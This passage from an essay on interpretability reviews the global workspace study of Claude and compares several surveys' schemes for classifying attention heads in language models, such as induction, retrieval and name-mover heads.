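Gurnee and colleagues also show how to apply a theory of the mind, global workspace theory, to a language model. The theory, which Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these processes. People can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Philosophers call this access consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it comes with subjective experience.

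They looked for representations that the model could put into words if asked. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of}\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad (t' \ge t) \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(h_\ell J_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

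Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity gives the logit lens. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves a direction for each token that generally makes the model more likely to output it. Combinations of at most about 25 such directions form what the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream at any layer.

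They then tested whether this small part does what the theory expects of a workspace:

- **Report.** After being asked to think of a sport, the model said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for rugby, it said "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the inside part, about 6% to 7% of the variance, put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%.
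- **Reasoning.** On 50 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the unspoken intermediate made the matching answer the likeliest in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.
- **Flexible use.** The same swap of France for China should change the answer to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions, swaps of this kind worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Number words did worst.
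- **Selectivity.** With a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French made the model name the language as French and give "Bonjour" as its word for "hello". But the model went on writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The last result is the most interesting for a theory of stages. Information about the passage's language takes one route through the model when the model has to name the language and another when it only has to keep writing. Line length is similar. The model uses it to decide where to break a line, but number words appear in the J-space only when a question requires the count. This is hard to describe in terms of stages, because both tasks include reading the passage.

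The researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly and faithfully their OV circuits copy J-space directions, then ablated the top 1% in the workspace layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. But the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09, and ablating the random heads caused no such drop. Drawing the random heads from the same layers avoids a weakness in *Cognitive Mirrors*.

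These broadcast heads don't fit any one of the four stages, because they relay content from one position to another whether it is a recalled fact, an intermediate result or something the user has asked the model to keep in mind. Similarly, "spider" and 42 both appear in the J-space in the workspace layers, although under the survey's scheme the first would count as recall and the second as reasoning.

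### What the theory's originators think

Anthropic asked outside experts to respond, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark and say the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but they also list several differences.

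Ignition is the sudden, all-or-none change in brain activity when a stimulus enters awareness. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it in Claude by blending the input vectors for two country names. In early layers, the internal state varied smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, but the whole residual stream showed the switch, and the J-space sharpened only somewhat sooner. They also cite Janiak and colleagues, who had earlier found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers. Deep networks may switch this way in general, with or without a workspace.

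The J-space also seemed to hold more than human working memory, about 25 concepts at once compared with three or four items in most estimates. Further experiments narrowed the gap. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any comma across all the workspace layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the words were related, such as animals, nearly the whole family of 80 appeared after the first few, including animals the model had not read yet. So the 25 are probably related words for a few ideas.

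Dehaene and Naccache also note that the J-space consists of directions shared by ordinary units, whereas the theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but give more weight to recurrence. Loops in the brain sustain the workspace over time, while a transformer only passes information forward. They suggest that depth might stand in for time, citing work that treats a transformer's layers as steps of a recurrent network. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers. For more steps, the model has to write tokens and read them back.

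This defence would also help the four stages, since it allows layers to correspond to successive moments of thought. But the comparison is limited, because a brain can vary how long it holds a thought, while a pass always ends after the same number of layers.

One experiment from these exchanges is the closest the study comes to a test of stages. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the France direction from late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both conditions, which suggests that those layers carry the word about to be output. Removing it from early workspace layers hardly affected naming the implied country, but when the task was to name a different one, the model said "France" about five times as often. Early and late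 layers seem to use the same concept for different purposes, and the evidence for this comes from intervening at each depth rather than from a label.

Some of the study's evidence is weaker than it looks. The lens selects directions that affect what the model says, so the link to verbal report is partly true by construction, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass it true by definition. They can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also don't know whether the first third of the layers seems empty because of how the model works or because of a limit of the lens. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name.

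The main results come from Anthropic's own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His commentary appears with Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

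## How other surveys sort heads, and how the four-stage labels have been used

Gurnee and colleagues could test predictions from global workspace theory on Claude, whereas Zheng and colleagues use their four stages mainly to organise the literature. This classification can be useful even if models don't think in stages, so it's worth comparing with those in other surveys.

No other survey since 2024 seems to sort attention heads by stages of thought. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes heads by their linguistic function, such as linking a verb to its object, and by whether they copy. Ferrando and colleagues mention a comparison between FFN neurons and the brain, in which early neurons resemble sensory neurons and late ones resemble motor neurons, but it does not cover heads.

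Induction heads, retrieval heads and name mover heads are a good test of any sorting rule because all three copy something from earlier in the text. Zheng and colleagues put induction heads under latent reasoning (LR) and the other two under in-context identification (ICI).

### Levels of knowledge

The scheme most similar to the four stages appeared two months earlier. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) borrow from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from remembering facts to creating something new. They use three levels: memorization, comprehension and application, and creation. The last combines Bloom's top three levels (analysing, evaluating and creating), which they find hard to separate.

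A level describes how demanding a use of knowledge is, while a stage describes when something happens. Wang, Yao and colleagues think the levels depend on one another, since a model can only apply what it has memorised correctly. But the memorising can happen during training, so their scheme doesn't require the levels to appear in order across the layers in a forward pass.

They place induction heads and retrieval heads together, under comprehension and application, because models reuse both across tasks. Retrieval heads, for example, help with long documents and chains of thought, and researchers have found them in four families of models. Grouping the two types seems better than putting them in different stages, because the usual test for retrieval heads can also pick out induction heads.

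Other work appears at two levels. The name-task circuit is listed under memorization, as a skill stored in a circuit, and under comprehension and application, as a circuit that GPT-2 reuses for a task about coloured objects. A study of capital cities by Lv and colleagues is also listed at both levels. The levels sort claims about knowledge, and the same heads can support several of them.

The scheme covers FFNs, so it can classify a fact that an FFN stores and a head moves in one place, instead of leaving part of it outside the survey. However, it has no equivalent of expression preparation (EP). Its standard of evidence is also loose. Wang, Yao and colleagues count a component as representing a piece of knowledge if an analysis method, such as a probe, can get the right answer out of it.

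### What researchers can read from a head

Ferrando and colleagues sort heads by which of their parts people understand. One group contains heads with interpretable attention patterns, such as previous-token, duplicate-token and syntactic heads. The other contains heads whose QK and OV circuits are both interpretable, such as induction, successor and copy-suppression heads.

Some tests for the latter group need only the weights. To detect copying, Ferrando and colleagues describe a proposal by Elhage and colleagues to multiply the OV circuit out over the vocabulary,

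$$M = W_E\, W_V W_O\, W_U$$

where $W_E$ holds the vector that each token starts with, and count the positive eigenvalues of $M$. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. Here are three invented heads with a vocabulary of two tokens:

| What the head does | Attending to A adds | Attending to B adds | Eigenvalues of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
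| Copies | 2 to A | 2 to B | 2, 2 |
| Suppresses | −2 to A | −2 to B | −2, −2 |
| Swaps | 2 to B | 2 to A | 2, −2 |

The test clearly separates copying from suppression. But a few positive eigenvalues are weak evidence of copying, because the head that swaps tokens has one positive eigenvalue even though it never copies.

This grouping shows what kind of evidence supports a head's name, which a stage label doesn't. Retrieval heads would start in the attention group because the Retrieval Score measures only attention. Name movers would go in the other group because researchers have tested both where they attend and what they write. But a head can change groups when someone studies its OV circuit, even if the model hasn't changed. Ferrando and colleagues put the previous-token head in the attention group, although they describe what it writes in their own account of induction.

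They also describe heads that matter only for certain inputs, such as code, non-English text or particular topics. These heads don't clearly belong to any one of the four stages, because a head that works only on code could be reading, recalling or preparing output.

### What happens when someone removes the head

Kadem and Zheng rank kinds of evidence rather than sorting heads by function. They adopt Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to people, and faithful explanations, which correctly predict what interventions do. People easily find stage names plausible, since everyone has some experience of recalling and reasoning.

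In one of their examples, the 2019 translation study by Voita and colleagues, positional heads had high attention weights but were among the least important heads when removed. Rare-word heads had lower weights and were essential. The four-stage survey by Zheng and colleagues lists both types as ICI heads that identify structure, whereas a scheme based on intervention would separate them.

Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that when two heads do the same job, sorting by intervention makes both look unimportant, because removing either one has little effect. GPT-2 Small's name movers and their backups are an example.

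*Causal Head Gating* (2025) turns the idea into an explicit rule. Each head gets a gate that scales its output. For a given task, the method fits the gates once under pressure to close, giving $G^-$, and once under pressure to stay open, giving $G^+$. A head whose gate stays open against the pressure is "facilitating", one whose gate closes against the pressure is "interfering", and one whose gate simply follows the pressure is "irrelevant". With invented gate values:

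| Head | $G^-$ | $G^+$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

(The paper prints the last formula as $G^-(1-G^+)$. That would give head C a score of 0.0025, so the two gates seem to have changed places.)

These labels are much easier to test than "reasoning" or "recall", but they don't describe how a head works. An induction head and a name mover could both be facilitating. A head's label can also change from task to task. Head 10.7 would probably count as interfering in the name task but facilitating on ordinary text.

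### What someone can do with the head

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers as a guide for people who want to change a model. It starts with the parts that can be changed, such as heads, neurons and the residual stream. It then lists six ways of locating the components responsible for a behaviour and three ways of steering them, and finishes with applications to alignment, capability and efficiency. It classes *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) as practical, like itself, and the four-stage survey as theoretical.

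This rule favors retrieval heads because they have a practical use. A model that reads a long document normally stores keys and values for every earlier token in every head. DuoAttention, a method in the copy of the four-stage survey's paper list, keeps the full store only for retrieval heads, which saves memory and time. The four stages have no category for this fact. Researchers have learned a great deal about circuits from name movers, but these heads have no comparable application, so a practical scheme would give them little space.

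The table shows where each survey's rule places the three heads. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from the rule but that the survey doesn't make.

| Sorting rule | Induction | Retrieval | Name mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of thought (Zheng and colleagues) | LR | ICI | ICI |
| Level of knowledge use (Wang, Yao and colleagues) | Comprehension and application | Comprehension and application | Two levels, through its circuit* |
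| Which parts people can read (Ferrando and colleagues) | QK and OV circuits | Attention pattern* | QK and OV circuits* |
| Evidence from intervention (Kadem and Zheng) | Ablation, in smaller models* | Masking, with a need for good controls* | Patching and ablation, hidden partly by backup heads* |
| Practical use (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*) | Little beyond explaining copying* | Efficiency* | Little so far* |

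The four stages have an advantage over all these rules because they put heads in an order that a newcomer can follow from question to answer. Ferrando and colleagues' groups don't show how a previous-token head and an induction head might fit into a larger computation, and the practical guide isn't meant to. But using the four stages requires somebody to decide which stage each head belongs to, and for these three heads the decision depends on whether finding a matching token counts as reasoning.

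### Categories from data and from weights

Researchers can also avoid choosing categories in advance. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treat each head's attention weights as a picture. They study StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, on 11 tasks in Java, such as filling in a variable name, a number or a closing bracket. The method works like this:

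1. Run the model on 256 tokens of code and record each head's attention weights as a 256 × 256 grid, on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large weights don't drown out the rest.
2. Cut the grid into squares of 32 × 32. Since a token can't attend to later tokens, only 36 of the 64 squares contain anything.
3. Train a vision model to fill in squares after hiding half of them.
4. Use the trained model to turn each picture into a vector, and cluster the vectors.

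Training used 72 million pictures and less than 100 hours of GPU time. A vision model trained on one size of StarCoder2 could also fill in pictures from another size, with an error 7% to 40% higher than that of the vision model trained on the other size. This suggests that similar patterns recur across the sizes, though all three belong to one family of code models.

Clustering heads by their attention patterns works at scale and may find patterns nobody has named. But it doesn't explain the clusters, and two heads with the same pattern may have different outputs. Induction heads show up as diagonal lines. A retrieval head that copies a sentence word by word should also produce a diagonal line, because at each step it attends to the next word to copy, so the method would probably group the two together. It would also have trouble with name movers, because what matters about them happens at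 a single position.

Katzy and colleagues used the pictures to predict whether a completion would be correct, with an accuracy of 55% to 70% depending on the task. Removing heads picked out this way raised the model's accuracy by 13.6%, but removing too many made the model collapse. They describe the method as a way to choose heads for closer study, which seems about right.

Elhelo and Geva (2025), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, infer what heads do without running the model. Their framework, MAPS, interprets a head's weights in terms of the vocabulary, much as the successor-head test does. It can estimate how strongly each head in the model performs a given operation, or look for a given head's most prominent operations. With it, they found heads that other researchers had already identified, along with more heads of the same kinds.

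A search over weights can cover every head and doesn't depend on a prompt template, unlike the studies behind the four-stage catalogue. But its results depend on the list of operations and on how much of a head's behaviour can be explained by single tokens. A table of what a head writes for each attended token also leaves out where the head attends, so all three example heads would probably be labelled "copying", and the difference between an induction head and a name mover would be lost.

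Either approach can produce untidy categories. For example, the heads in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B are mostly mixed. Nearly half attend mainly to distant content words, and most of the others attend mainly to nearby text. Zheng and colleagues' scheme looks neater partly because it sorts names that researchers had already given to the clearest cases.

### What later papers cite the survey for

Later papers mostly cite Zheng and colleagues for the general point that heads specialise. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* cites them for the finding that certain sets of heads perform distinct functions, then discusses copy suppression, induction heads and retrieval heads without mentioning any of the four stages. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* cites them, along with Ferrando and colleagues, as examples of work that studies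 heads while a model is running. Katzy and colleagues do cite the survey for its "broader taxonomies of head roles", but they derive their own categories by clustering.

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses little of the four-stage scheme. Nie, Ding and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues for the claim that heads specialise, and reason that some heads might pick out the important steps in a long chain of thought. To find these heads, they had three language models label steps as essential or redundant, then paired every essential step with every redundant one. A head's score is the share of pairs in which it attends more to the essential step while the model writes its final answer. With three essential steps and two redundant ones, there are six pairs, so a head that attends more to the essential step in five of them scores 0.83.

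Most heads scored around 0.5 (the score expected from guessing) or below, but the best reached 0.95 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.96 in a larger one. Nie and colleagues call the best ones key-focus heads and use their attention during training to discourage redundant steps. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8% and its answers became about 60% shorter. The method they built on reached 62.2% with longer answers, so the heads seem to have helped shorten answers more than improve accuracy.

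Nie and colleagues never say which stage these heads belong to, and their findings don't depend on it. The stage would be hard to decide, because the heads select reasoning (LR) from text the model has already written (ICI) while it prepares its final answer (EP).

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses language much closer to the survey's. It says that heads process information in ways that approximate human cognitive tasks, uses names such as "Previous Head" and "Rare Words Head", and divides methods into modeling-free and modeling-required. But its discussion of heads doesn't use the four stages, and it classifies scores such as the Retrieval Score as modeling-free, while Zheng and colleagues classify them as modeling-required.

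Bi and colleagues searched nine models that accept pictures for "visual heads", which attend to the parts of the input that encode an image. Attention to the image was high in the first layers, fell, rose again in later layers and then tapered off, though a few heads attended to the image again at the very end. If attending to the image counts as reading the problem, that stage occurs at least twice in these models. This fits Zheng and colleagues' view that stages can repeat, but not the simple map from stages to layers.

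None of these papers assigns a head to KR, ICI, LR or EP. They are a small sample, and other papers may well use the stages, but even researchers with a strong interest in cognition have done without them. Ma and colleagues, for instance, drew up their own list of eight functions. One likely reason is that a stage label, unlike a type name such as "retrieval head", doesn't come with a test that other people can run on a new model.

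### The public paper list

Zheng and colleagues' public paper list could have kept the scheme in use after the survey came out, but they seem to have stopped updating it early. An Ecosyste.ms record of the repository from late August 2025 dates the last change to 2 March 2025, and the newest paper on the list is from 17 February 2025. Unless they have resumed since, the list lacks more than a year and a half of research, including the experiments that compared task recognition with task learning head by head and most of the 2026 studies of whether head labels are reliable.

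The later entries also show why the maintainers might have preferred to tag papers by type of head. Two papers from October 2024 concern "safety heads", and one reports that removing these heads makes a model less safe but hardly affects how helpful it is. Such a head could be detecting that a request is harmful (ICI), determining that the model will refuse (LR) or wording the refusal (EP). The ablation shows that the head matters for safety, but not which of these it does.
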